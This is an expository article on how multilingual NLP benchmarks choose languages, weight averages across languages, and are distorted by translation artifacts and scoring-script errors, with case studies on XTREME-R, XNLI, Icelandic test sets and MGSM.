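A sample's number of languages is a poor guide to its diversity on either measure. MasakhaPOS has almost twice as many languages as TyDiQA but covers fewer features. MKQA, a question-answering set, has a below-average mean distance because it contains several clusters of similar languages, such as Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Most samples of 30 or more languages had a mean distance between 0.6 and 0.7. The inflection test reached 0.76, so a large sample can be more varied if researchers choose the languages carefully.

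Grambank inclusion rises with the number of languages, but Ploeger and colleagues found that it levels off at about 40. This is because a sample of 40 has nearly all the common feature values, and those it lacks are mostly rare. If a share *q* of the world's languages has a certain value, a random sample of *n* languages misses it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a value found in 10% of languages, the chance of missing it is 31% with 11 languages and 1.5% with 40. For a value found in 2% of languages, the chance is still 45% with 40. Real samples do worse than random ones because the languages that researchers add tend to resemble those they already have.

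XTREME-R added ten languages to XTREME, six of them Indo-European. By the indices that Ruder and colleagues used, typological diversity fell from 0.43 to 0.42 and family diversity from 0.38 to 0.34. The family index is the number of families divided by the number of languages, so it falls when most of the new languages come from families already in the benchmark.

The levelling-off does not mean that 40 languages are enough, because feature value inclusion counts a value as covered once a single language has it, and one language is thin evidence of how a model handles a whole type. Languages also combine features in characteristic ways, and even the sample with the highest inclusion in the survey left some regions of Grambank's range nearly empty. Both measures also depend on linguists' descriptions of languages, which are incomplete. Ploeger and colleagues had to exclude languages for which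 URIEL had less than 5% of the syntactic information, which affected 31 papers. The measures are therefore least informative about the least-studied languages. The team has since developed a systematic method for choosing languages, but in the 2024 paper it used existing scores to examine how much a skewed sample matters.

### Regrouping the XTREME-R scores

Languages differ in how they inflect words, that is, how they change them to mark things like number and tense. English uses suffixes, as in "book" and "books". Swahili often uses prefixes, as in *kitabu* (book) and *vitabu* (books). The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) sorts languages by which of the two they prefer. Ploeger and colleagues used its categories to regroup the published XTREME-R results. For XLM-R on Tatoeba, the task of finding a sentence's translation, they obtained these averages:

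| Type of inflection | Languages | XLM-R's accuracy on Tatoeba |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly suffixing | 28 | 82.10% |
| Weakly suffixing | 3 | 76.37% |
| Little affixation (few prefixes or suffixes) | 3 | 77.43% |
| Prefixes and suffixes about equally | 1 (Basque) | 58.60% |
| Weakly prefixing | 1 (Swahili) | 31.30% |
| Strongly prefixing | 0 | none |
| Not classified in WALS | 5 | 63.74% |

The plain average over the 41 languages is 77.29%. The published average that counts each group equally is 64.92%, which is 12.4 points lower. This figure is the mean of all six scores in the table, including one for languages without a WALS classification, although Ploeger and colleagues state that it excludes them. Without those languages, the plain average of the remaining 36 is 79.17% and the mean of the five groups is 65.16%, a slightly larger gap of 14.0 points.

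Most of the drop comes from two languages, Swahili and Basque. In the plain average of the classified languages, Swahili has a weight of 1/36, or just under 3%. When the five groups count equally, its weight rises to 20%, which is 28 times that of any strongly suffixing language. Without Swahili, the drop shrinks from 14.0 points to 6.9, and without Basque as well, it shrinks to 2.5. The regrouped score therefore depends heavily on Swahili and is a weak estimate for prefixing languages in general.

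It is also unclear whether prefixes make Swahili hard for XLM-R. Swahili was the model's worst language on XNLI, but it scored above the model's average on the question-answering task TyDiQA-GoldP (66.4 against 64.3) and on labelling names (69.9 against 64.4). If prefixes were the main obstacle, Swahili would probably do badly more consistently. Swahili also has a small Wikipedia and no close relative among the languages of most tasks. With only one language in the group, nobody can separate the effect of its grammar from those of its training data and family.

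How much XLM-R's average changes depends on which feature is used to group the languages. WALS also classifies languages by their usual order of subject, verb and object. The table shows how many points the average changes when each inflection group or each word-order group counts equally. These are the published figures, with any unclassified languages forming an extra group.

| Task | By inflection | By word order |
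|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba | −12.36 | −4.46 |
| Mewsli-X | −9.52 | −0.09 |
| UD-POS | −3.84 | +2.50 |
| XCOPA | −3.28 | −3.06 |
| XNLI | −2.70 | −0.67 |
| WikiANN-NER | −2.41 | +0.67 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | −1.72 | −1.49 |
| LAReQA | −0.22 | −1.44 |
| XQuAD | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| MLQA | +0.62 | −1.88 |

The average falls on eight of the ten tasks under either grouping, which supports the general claim that a skewed choice of languages makes scores look somewhat too good. The median change is small, at −2.6 points by inflection and −1.1 by word order, though Tatoeba changes far more. On Mewsli-X, the task of matching names to descriptions, the average falls 9.5 points, again because of a single language, Persian, which is alone in its inflection group. For mT5 on TyDiQA-GoldP, grouping by inflection raises the average by 1.8 points because mT5 scored highest on Swahili, at 87.2.

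Labelling parts of speech (UD-POS) provides better evidence for the argument, because five languages score low rather than one. XLM-R averaged 46.0 in five languages with little affixation, including Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog and Yoruba, and 79.8 in 28 strongly suffixing languages. The unclassified languages happen to score well here, so counting them as a group reduces the drop from 6.7 points to 3.8. However, the five low-scoring languages also differ from most of the others in more than inflection. Thai has its own script, for example, and Yoruba has very little digital text.

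The word-order results have the same problem. On XNLI, languages with no dominant word order score best as a group, but the group contains only German and Greek. German has one of the largest Wikipedias, so the group's high score could partly reflect the link between Wikipedia size and scores rather than a benefit from free word order. To isolate the effect of grammar, researchers would need several languages of each type with similar amounts of text and similar scripts, which XTREME-R does not have. It includes no strongly prefixing languages, so changing how the scores are weighted cannot account for that group.

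### What each way of averaging measures

Giving every language equal weight depends on how the scores are averaged. The TyDiQA-GoldP test sets range from 323 to 2,719 questions, so pooling all the questions would give the largest set more than eight times the weight of the smallest. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages, avoids this by averaging within each language first and then across languages. Its specification also calls for an average over pairs of question language and evidence language, so that common pairs do not outweigh rare ones. Results are to be reported separately by script and language family as well.

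The right weights depend on what the average is for. Anastasopoulos (2019), in *A note on evaluating multilingual benchmarks*, advised caution with plain averages, especially in claims about multilinguality, and suggested also averaging by language family. If half the languages in a test are close relatives, a plain average mostly reflects how a model does in that family. Giving each family equal weight corrects for this, and giving each grammatical type equal weight does the same when many of the languages have similar structures.

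An average can also weight languages by their number of speakers. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2022) weights each language in proportion to *n*^τ, where *n* is its number of speakers. Setting τ = 0 gives the plain average, in which every language counts equally, and τ = 1 counts every speaker equally. Values in between favor languages with more speakers, but less strongly than τ = 1 does.

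XNLI shows how much these choices matter, because Ruder and colleagues published XLM-R's score in each of its 15 languages:

| What counts equally | XLM-R's average on XNLI |
|---|---|
| Each speaker (rough counts) | 80 to 81% |
| Each language | 79.2% |
| Each family, with Indo-European split into branches | 78.7% |
| Each word-order group | 78.6% |
| Each family | 77.4% |
| Each inflection group | 76.5% |

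The speaker-weighted average depends on whether it counts second-language speakers. Weighting by speakers raises the average because English, XLM-R's best language, has so many. This average sensibly measures how well a model serves the people who speak these 15 languages, but it is weak evidence about whether the model's abilities carry over to other languages. The averages by family or type are better evidence of that, although they give great weight to a few languages.

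There is no neutral way to define the groups either. Pikuliak and Šimko (2023), in *Average Is Not Enough*, pointed out that Indo-European could be counted as one family or as several branches, such as Slavic and Germanic. On XNLI, that choice changes the result by more than a point. They also warned that a family's average can hide large differences between its languages. Scores for the Indo-European languages in XNLI range from 71.7% in Urdu to 88.7% in English.

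Some developers may care more about their model's worst language than about its average score. Pikuliak and Šimko connected the average to utilitarianism, which adds up benefits regardless of who gets them, and the minimum to prioritarianism, which gives more weight to the worst off. XLM-R's minimum on XNLI is 71.2%, in Swahili. But the minimum is fragile. On labelling names, XLM-R's lowest score is 1.5, in Thai, probably because of how the test divides text that has no spaces between words. Adding languages to a benchmark can also lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model will tend to look worse on a broader test. The average of the worst group of languages would be steadier, provided that the group has more than one or two languages.

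The choice of languages matters most when it changes which method looks better. Pikuliak and Šimko reanalysed a comparison of two ways to train models to label names in 41 languages. One transferred the skill from several other languages and averaged 64.5. The other trained on a small amount of data in the target language alone and averaged 62.1. A developer going by the averages would choose transfer. Pikuliak and Šimko plotted the results on a map that places languages with similar grammar close together, and found that transfer won only within a cluster of European languages. Training on the target language alone worked better for all the non-European languages and for five European languages that do not use the Latin alphabet (Greek, Russian, Macedonian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian). Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages made up 55% of the sample, which was enough to give transfer the higher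 average.

Pikuliak and Šimko said that they picked this case because it was the clearest they had, and that they would not expect such a strong bias in most papers. It still shows that an average can favour the wrong method for most of the world's languages. Looking at individual languages is also useful, because neither a plain average nor an average by language family would have revealed the role of the alphabet.

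A poor weighting scheme can also create patterns in the scores. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a large comparison of models, reports that Germanic languages scored well above the mean and that Bantu and Afro-Asiatic languages scored well below it. But its measure multiplies each family's average score by the family's share of all experiments, so a family can rank high partly because researchers tested it often. The Iranian languages have an average score of 0.31 over 320 experiments and get a value of 0.05. Basque has a higher average of 0.54, but over only ten experiments, and gets 0.003.

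None of these schemes can account for languages that a benchmark leaves out. On XNLI, no set of weights can bring XLM-R's average below 71.2%, its lowest score in any of the 15 languages. XNLI doesn't include Wolof or Quechua, so the average would be the same even if the model did much worse in them. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) concluded that researchers tend to overestimate what multilingual models can do in low-resource languages. Changing the weights can partly correct for a benchmark that has too few languages of some type, but if it has none, researchers have to build new tests.

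### Which languages have tests in 2026

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks. Many benchmarks reuse older data, so the team broke the 51 down into 242 distinct datasets and counted each combination of dataset and language once. A Claude model extracted the details and supporting passages from each benchmark's paper, and people checked them. The audit deals with coverage, contamination and how developers report multilingual results.

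The 242 datasets cover 219 languages, about 3% of the world's total. These languages come from 29 families, but 83 of them, or 38%, are Indo-European. Another 39 belong to Atlantic-Congo, the main branch of Niger-Congo, almost entirely because of benchmarks made specifically for African languages. Austroasiatic (the family of Vietnamese and Khmer) and Tai-Kadai (the family of Thai) are represented by only three languages each, and Quechuan by two.

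Most of the languages use the Latin script. The next most common scripts are Devanagari, Arabic, and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts. Only one to three benchmarks include the Khmer script, the Burmese script or Ge'ez, the script of Amharic. Script coverage matters because a model breaks text into pieces before processing it and may do this much less efficiently in some scripts, which a test in Latin script would not expose.

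The datasets cover 62 languages from sub-Saharan Africa, the most of any region, followed by 45 from Europe and 43 from South Asia. The audit's abstract describes coverage of the Americas and Central Asia as close to zero, but its appendix lists 14 languages for the Americas and 9 for Central Asia and calls this modest representation. Coverage is closer to zero in Oceania, where the datasets include two of over 1,400 living languages.

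These counts depend on which benchmarks the team included. Fifteen of the 51 are specifically for Indian languages, which helps explain why South Asia is so well covered and why Hindi is among the most tested languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. Swahili is among them even though it has so little digital text. If researchers often use it to represent African languages, good results in Swahili may raise expectations for languages that have received much less attention.

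At the other end are languages that appear in only one dataset, so their results can't be checked against a second test. The audit reports 48 such languages out of 219 but gives their share as 36% or 37%. However, 48 of 219 is 22%, and 37% would be about 81 languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues also describe the 36% as languages found in a single benchmark, which is a different count because one benchmark can contain several datasets. The true share of languages with only one dataset could therefore be from about a fifth to more than a third.

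A count of languages also doesn't show how thoroughly researchers test each one. The audit rates languages from 0 to 5 by how much data is available in them, and about 65% of the 219 languages are in the two lowest classes. But the 160 languages in the three lowest classes typically have tests in only one to three of the audit's 15 task categories, compared with a median of 14 for the ten languages in the top class.

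In the lowest class, translation makes up 29% of the testing, and classification, which includes judging whether a text is positive or negative, makes up another 25%. Coding, safety and following instructions account for about 1% each. Any average for coding or safety therefore comes almost entirely from languages with plenty of data, whatever weights researchers use. A developer who reports testing a model in one of the least-resourced languages may have tested only translation or classification.

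## How translation leaves clues in the wording of test questions

For most languages, the cheapest way to get a new test is to translate an English one. Even a correct translation usually contains some translationese, the distinctive wording of translated text. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) lists four of its features: translators simplify, spell out what the original left implicit, prefer conventional phrasing, and carry over patterns from the source language. Linguists have written about translationese since at least 1986. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) found that it affects even models that answer questions about pictures.

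Some of these features can make a test easier. If a Turkish question keeps English word order and vocabulary, a model trained mainly on English needs to transfer less of what it learned to Turkish. For this reason, *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* warns that machine-translated tests can overstate a model's ability in a language. Simpler phrasing may also make the questions easier. A model fine-tuned on machine-translated examples, as most of the leading XTREME entries were, has also seen a lot of text worded like translated questions.

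Translation can also make a test harder by producing sentences that no native speaker would write, or by removing a pattern in the English wording that helped models guess the answer. Translation removed such a pattern in XNLI.

### Shared words in XNLI

Each XNLI item pairs a premise with a hypothesis. In the English data, a hypothesis that follows from its premise often repeats many of its words, so models fine-tuned on this data learned to favour "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. But professional translators worked on the test set's premises and hypotheses separately, so the same English word could become two different words in the same item.

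Suppose the premise is "My brother has left the car in the garage" and the hypothesis is "The car is in the garage." Five of the six words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. One translator might render the premise in Spanish as *Mi hermano ha dejado el coche en el garaje*. Another, who sees only the hypothesis, might write *El auto está en la cochera*. Both translations are correct, but only two of the six words in the Spanish hypothesis, *el* and *en*, occur in the premise. If the second translator had used the first one's words, the hypothesis would have been *El coche está en el garaje*, and the overlap would again be five out of six. The right label is entailment in every version, but a model that relies on shared words is more likely to miss it when only two are shared.

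XLM-R made this kind of mistake after fine-tuning on the original English pairs. Each of the three labels is correct for a third of the XNLI items, but the model answered "entailment" for 32.4% of the English items and only 27.0% on average in the other languages, where it chose "neutral" too often. When Artetxe and colleagues adjusted its outputs so that each label appeared equally often in every language, its average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.4%. They did this only to diagnose the problem, since the adjustment uses information about the answers.

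They then changed the training data by machine-translating the English pairs into Finnish and back (back-translation). They translated each premise and hypothesis separately, as XNLI's translators had, and the two shared fewer words as a result. They also fine-tuned XLM-R on the Finnish version. Neither method added examples, and Finnish is not one of XNLI's languages. To see what happens without translation, they had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish, which professional translators then translated into English.

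| XLM-R's fine-tuning data | XNLI, original English | XNLI, average of 14 translations | Transfer gap | New pairs, original Spanish | New pairs, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.4% | 80.4% | 10.0 points | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| English, back-translated through Finnish | 89.5% | 82.7% | 6.8 points | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 90.2% | 82.9% | 7.3 points | 81.1% | 78.3% |

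Both changes raised accuracy in all 14 translated languages of XNLI and lowered it slightly in English. Fine-tuning on Finnish raised accuracy in Swahili from 72.8% to 76.5%. Scores on the pairs originally written in Spanish barely changed, so the model had become better at translated text rather than at languages other than English. The model fine-tuned on original English scored 3.5 points higher on these pairs in Spanish than in English, because the English was the translation.

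Translation therefore lowered XNLI scores and made the transfer gap look too large. About 3 points of XLM-R's 10-point gap seem to come from translation rather than from the change of language. This estimate is rough because the machine-translated training data only approximates what human translators did to the test, so the true effect could be larger. However, 0.9 points of the narrowing with back-translated data comes from a lower English score.

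It is also debatable which score is misleading, because the English score benefits from a shortcut. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledged that translation could be seen as removing a flaw from the original test. But training on back-translated pairs had mixed results in English tests of particular weaknesses. It raised XLM-R's accuracy from 67.3% to 76.7% on robustness to word overlap but lowered it from 78.4% to 60.6% on understanding opposites.

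The experiments also cast doubt on the usual explanation of why fine-tuning on machine-translated examples helps. On Spanish XNLI, XLM-R scored 85.5% after training on original English, 87.1% after training on machine-translated Finnish and 87.5% after training on machine-translated Spanish. Most of the gain came from training on translated text, and only a little came from that text being in Spanish.

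The effect was much smaller on XQuAD, whose translators worked on each question together with its paragraph. The various kinds of translated training data changed XLM-R's average from 79.0 to between 78.7 and 79.5.

### Piecewise translation since 2020

XLM-R learned to rely on shared words during fine-tuning, so the 3-point estimate is weak evidence about current chatbots, which developers test by prompting. But benchmark builders still translate questions and answers separately, and *Recovered in Translation* (2026) found that this had caused grammatical and contextual mismatches in current benchmarks.

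In a multiple-choice test, a grammatical mismatch between a translated question and its options can help or hurt a model. If a Spanish question ends with the masculine article *un* and only the correct option is a masculine noun, a model can pick that option from the grammar alone. If the translator had written *una* instead, the correct option would look wrong.

The problem is worse when builders assemble questions from templates. MLAMA, a multilingual test of factual knowledge, uses translated templates and inserts names into them without adjusting the grammar. In Russian, for example, "the capital of France" is *stolitsa Frantsii*, but inserting the dictionary form of the name gives *stolitsa Frantsiya*, roughly "the capital France". *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) compared MLAMA's templates in four Slavic languages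 with whole-sentence translations by Google Translate and ChatGPT. Models scored higher on the whole sentences, so the templates had understated the models' knowledge.

### An audit of Chinese test questions

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure how much English-derived clues add to scores on tests translated into Chinese. They described the effect of translation as

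*S*(translated) − *S*(natural) = *T* + *E*

where *S* is a model's score, *T* is the "translation tax", meaning the points gained from clues, and *E* is the effect of translation errors, which lowers the score. Nobody has the perfectly natural version of the test, and a single comparison cannot separate *T* from *E*. Lin and colleagues therefore made several comparisons, using 228 questions from the Chinese version of MMMLU and 100 from Belebele.

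First, they had a model translate the Chinese questions back into English and gave three OpenAI models both the original English and the back-translation. Second, they compared scores on the translated MMMLU questions with those on 545 INCLUDE questions from Chinese exams. Third, they had a model rewrite 119 of the MMMLU questions in more natural Chinese without changing the content or the answers.

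| Comparison | Models | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English minus back-translated English | Three OpenAI models | +2.2 | 0.1 to 4.4 |
| Translated exam minus native exam | GPT-4o | +0.2 | −6.4 to 6.5 |
| Translated exam minus native exam | GPT-4o mini | +2.9 | −4.3 to 10.1 |
| Translated exam minus native exam | GPT-5.4 mini | +1.2 | −5.7 to 7.6 |
| Translated exam minus native exam | DeepSeek | −7.8 | −14.3 to −1.5 |
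| Translated exam minus native exam | Qwen-Max | −12.5 | −19.0 to −5.9 |
| Translated exam minus native exam | GLM-4.5 | +4.0 | −3.7 to 11.5 |
| Rewritten Chinese minus translated Chinese | Three OpenAI models | +2.4 | −0.9 to 5.9 |
| Rewritten Chinese minus translated Chinese | DeepSeek and Qwen-Max | +2.5 | −1.7 to 7.1 |

The first result is weak evidence of a tax. Back-translation can introduce errors and awkward English, either of which would lower scores, and the comparison does not test the models in Chinese. Much of the difference also comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which often returned no readable answer. Without it, the estimate falls to 1.5 points and the interval includes zero.

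DeepSeek and Qwen-Max did much worse on the translated exam, MMMLU, than on the native one, INCLUDE, which is the opposite of what we would expect if English clues inflated every model's score. Part of the reason may be that the exams have different questions. Models from Chinese developers may have trained on more Chinese exam material, which would help them on INCLUDE regardless of how well MMMLU was translated.

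Only the rewriting experiment keeps the content the same. In that experiment, a positive difference means that natural wording raised scores, the opposite of what one would expect if English clues were inflating them. The overall effect could be zero, but Lin and colleagues found that it differed sharply between types of question. Excluding GLM-4.5, natural wording raised scores by 10.3 points on "high-residue" questions and lowered them by 1.5 points on "low-residue" ones.

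Those labels were based on the models' errors, not on a judgment of how English the wording was. A question counted as high-residue if all three OpenAI models got it right in English and at least one got it wrong in Chinese, and as low-residue if all three got it right in both. Some of the errors on high-residue questions will have been bad luck, so a second attempt would correct some of them even if the new wording were no better. On low-residue questions, the OpenAI models had no errors to correct. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain much of the contrast. The rewrites were also imperfect. On the 46 questions that two human checkers both accepted, scores rose by only 0.9 points on average, with an interval from −4.2 to 6.8.

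An earlier run by Lin and colleagues suggested that natural wording affected English-centred and Chinese-optimised models differently. They then found that the prompts in that run had labelled every answer option twice. After they fixed this and excluded GLM-4.5, which now gave readable answers only 34% of the time, the effect of natural wording no longer differed between the two groups. Small changes in prompt format can therefore matter as much as the wording effects the team was trying to measure.

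A single correction would subtract the same number of points from every score on a translated test. Qwen-Max already scores lower on the translated exam than on the native one, and subtracting 2.2 points would widen that gap. If anything, the rewriting experiment suggests adding points. The right correction could also vary from question to question, so even a good estimate for one model and test might not suit another. The audit also covers only Chinese, which has far more training text than most languages.

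### Machine translation compared with human translation

Testing a model in hundreds of languages is affordable only with machine translation. For *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, a team at the University of Amsterdam machine-translated four classification tests into 198 languages. Where human translations also existed, accuracy on the two versions differed by an average of 2.6 points, in either direction. On XNLI, machine translation raised XLM-R's accuracy from 75% to 80% in Hindi and from 70% to 74% in Swahili, but lowered it from 83% to 78% in Spanish.

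The team suspected that translationese had made some of the machine-translated questions easier. Errors in the human translations could also have made them seem easier by comparison. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, found that some of XNLI's human translations no longer match their labels, especially in languages with little training text, in which they include Hindi and Urdu. These errors make the transfer gap look too large. At least part of the five-point rise in Hindi may therefore have come from the machine translation being better than the human one, rather than from clues to the answers.

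The effect of machine translation also depends on the model. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the likelier ending of a short story, XLM-R's accuracy changed by no more than one point in any language. Aya-101, which the team prompted rather than fine-tuned, lost an average of 4.7 points across the same ten languages.

The team also used its translations to check whether the low-resource languages in existing tests are typical. On XCOPA, XLM-R averaged 66.4% in the original test's low-resource languages but 61.7% in the team's larger set of low-resource languages. BLOOMZ, another prompted model, scored 63.0% and 54.3%. The original selections overestimated performance in low-resource languages by 4.7 and 8.7 points. The difference comes from which languages the tests include rather than from translationese, because all four averages come from machine-translated questions. Poor translation into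 lesser-known languages may have exaggerated it, however. Aya-101 was a partial exception, doing slightly better in the larger set on two of its three tasks.

Machine translation seems to lower scores more consistently when models have to write a short answer. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) tested local knowledge in 31 languages in *MultiLoKo* and found that every model scored lower on average on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the few models that swapped places did not have statistically different scores. The ranking of languages by difficulty was less stable, with a correlation of 0.88, so a developer could choose the wrong languages to improve.

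Two quite different tests can still rank strong models above weak ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on a quiz from Norway's public broadcaster. The rankings had a correlation of 0.85, although MMLU is an American exam and the quiz is largely about Norway. A high correlation between two translations therefore does not guarantee that they will agree on which of two similar models is better.

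Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets*, found such a disagreement in Finnish when they gave models a human and a machine translation of ARC-Challenge, a set of American school science questions. Scores were fairly close, and the ranking by model size stayed the same. But base models did better on one translation and their chat-tuned counterparts did better on the other, so a developer's conclusion about whether chat training had helped or hurt in Finnish would have depended on which translation they used.

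### Flawed questions in Icelandic

Translated questions can be flawed even when scores are similar. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from 12 Icelandic tests. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, rated each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last category included clearly machine-translated text.

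The raters judged none of the 250 items from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag to be valid. In a small sample from machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10% were valid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated two sets of ARC-Challenge questions. In one, 20% of the sampled items were valid and 37% were severely flawed, while in the other 55% were valid and 7% severely flawed. The sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Icelandic, had no severely flawed items. The exact percentages are uncertain because the raters often disagreed on some of the tests and sometimes knew that a test was machine-translated.

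Belebele also did badly, although its makers reported using only human translators. In one question, the answer options are places, but the Icelandic version translates the correct one, Turkey, as *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues concluded that the translators had probably used machine translation for at least some of the work.

An Icelandic reader would be puzzled to find *kalkúnn*, the bird, in a list of places, but a model that connects the word with the English "turkey" might still find the right answer. The same could happen with a science question that still contains the English phrase "bi-flagellate autotroph". Other errors remove information a model needs. One version of ARC-Challenge replaced names with Icelandic ones, so a question about Louis Pasteur's treatment of milk became a question about Louis Guðmundsson. In the other version, one question consists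 only of the Icelandic word for "gases", repeated 399 times.

Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how these flaws affect scores or rankings. Meaningless questions would push every model's score towards chance, while leftover English would favour the models that know English best. The same test could therefore understate one model's ability in Icelandic and overstate another's.

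## Translation and scoring errors that make models look worse

MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, is the clearest case of a test that understated models' abilities. Professional translators put the first 250 test problems of GSM8K, an English collection, into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* reports that the translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation, and that an additional translator checked a random subset. But six of the ten languages had only one translator, so most of the translations depended on one person's reading of the English. The answer to each problem is the same whole number in every language, so any difference in scores looks like a difference in ability.

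In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a Google study, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) gave the problems to eleven models, at first using the published questions and a common scoring script. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.6% and 82.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% and 88.4%. All three did better in Swahili than in French, with GPT-5 scoring 95.2% in Swahili. Models have far more French than Swahili to learn from, so weak French was an unlikely explanation, and Peter and colleagues began to check the test itself.

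### Faulty questions

Some translations change the question. In one English question, a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". The German version has *jedes weitere Glas*, "each additional glass". Ten glasses cost $40 under the English wording (five at $5 and five at $3) but $32 under the German (one at $5 and nine at $3). A model that follows the German wording correctly gives an answer that doesn't match the key. Another German question asks how many girls are in the scouts instead of how many are not, and a third turns "5 less" into "5 times less".

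Peter and colleagues also revised some of the English questions. One was wrong because it gave Adrien's salary as 30% higher than Lylah's, while the expected answer is right only if hers is 30% lower than his. Others have two reasonable readings. For example, if Kylie collects 25 shells on Monday and "2 times more" on Tuesday, Tuesday's total could be 50 or 75. Another question asks how many fish two people caught, but the expected answer includes starfish in the total.

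An unclear English question can lower the English score too, so it does not necessarily widen the transfer gap. But a translator may have to choose one reading, and will sometimes choose the one that doesn't match the answer key. In *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, dardem, a user of the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, reported a related problem in another multilingual mathematics test, where three wrong answers in the English key had carried over into other languages.

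*Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that machine-translated Spanish versions of MMLU had turned "John Constable" into "Juan Alguacil" and "Stephen King" into "Esteban Rey". When the researchers corrected the Spanish of questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish, the model got a significant share of them right. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) corrected recent French and Telugu test sets by hand, which changed some models' scores by almost 10%.

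### Correct answers that the script misread

The MGSM prompt asked models to reason in steps and then write a whole number after a keyword, such as *Réponse* in French. The scoring script, which came from Kaggle, a site that hosts benchmarks and data-science contests, deletes commas, treats a dot as a decimal point and takes the last number after the keyword. These rules suit English, but a model answering in French may write two thousand as "2 000", which the script reads as 000, or as "2.000", which it reads as 2. It also reads a price of "12,00" as 1200.

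Models often answered the Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, which the scoring script did not convert. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights, therefore scored only 45.2% in Bengali. With converted numerals and a revised script, it scored 86.4% on the same questions.

The revised script takes the last number anywhere in the reply, drops a final ",00" or ".00" and ignores any other dots and commas. It helped mostly in French, Bengali and Spanish, and changed no model's score in German. It can also be too generous, because it would accept 1.8 when the right answer is 18. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that the last number in a reply was sometimes not the model's answer, which gave some models undeserved credit. They replaced the script with a majority vote of three language models acting as judges.

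Format rules can distort comparisons between languages in either direction. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on eight English benchmarks and their machine translations into Bengali. Its strict scoring accepted only replies that began with the expected answer. It also used a GPT-based judge to assess whether each reply was correct, regardless of format.

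| Model | English minus Bengali, strict scoring | English minus Bengali, judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | −17.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Average of ten models | 18.0 points | 16.9 points |

DeepSeek-R1 broke the format in 49% of its English replies and 20% of its Bengali ones, so strict scoring made it look better in Bengali than in English. Qwen2.5 broke it in 25% of its Bengali replies and almost never in English, which more than tripled the apparent gap between its scores in the two languages. Mistral 7B broke it in over 70% of replies in both languages, and the low scores hid a large difference between them. Across the ten models these errors nearly cancelled out, so most of the average gap has some other cause. Mistranslation may explain part of it, because nobody checked the Bengali questions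 one by one.

### Repairing the questions

To find faulty MGSM questions, Peter and colleagues looked for translated questions that most of the strong models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated each one, and Gemini checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. If the models still failed on the new version, the team repeated the process or, when the English seemed ambiguous, rewrote the original question with Gemini's help. According to *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), the corrected set, MGSM-Rev2, changes an average of 15.8% of the questions in each language, or about 40 of 250.

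Peter and colleagues published the scores for every combination of old and new questions and scoring. These are GPT-5's:

| Questions | Scoring | English | French | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| Original | Revised | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| Corrected | Original | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 points |
| Corrected | Revised | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

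The revised scoring gave GPT-5 credit for 25 more French questions, and correcting the questions added another 21. The remaining gap of 1.2 points is three questions, too few to distinguish from chance on a test of this size.

Correcting only the questions or only the scoring script can make it seem that the errors had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.6% on the original Bengali questions with either scoring script. On the corrected questions, it scored 95.2% with the old script and 99.2% with the new one. The corrected questions may have led the model to use Bengali numerals more often, in which case the old script would have cancelled out the improvement.

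The procedure tends to raise scores because only failed questions are revised. Models sometimes fail a sound question through bad luck or because they are weak in the language. If a team keeps rewording such a question until the models solve it, the results no longer show that weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified most of the changes to MGSM as clearer wording, with corrections of wrong values the second most common type. English scores also rose, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Rewording a random sample of questions that the models had already passed would help show how much of the improvement comes from easier wording.

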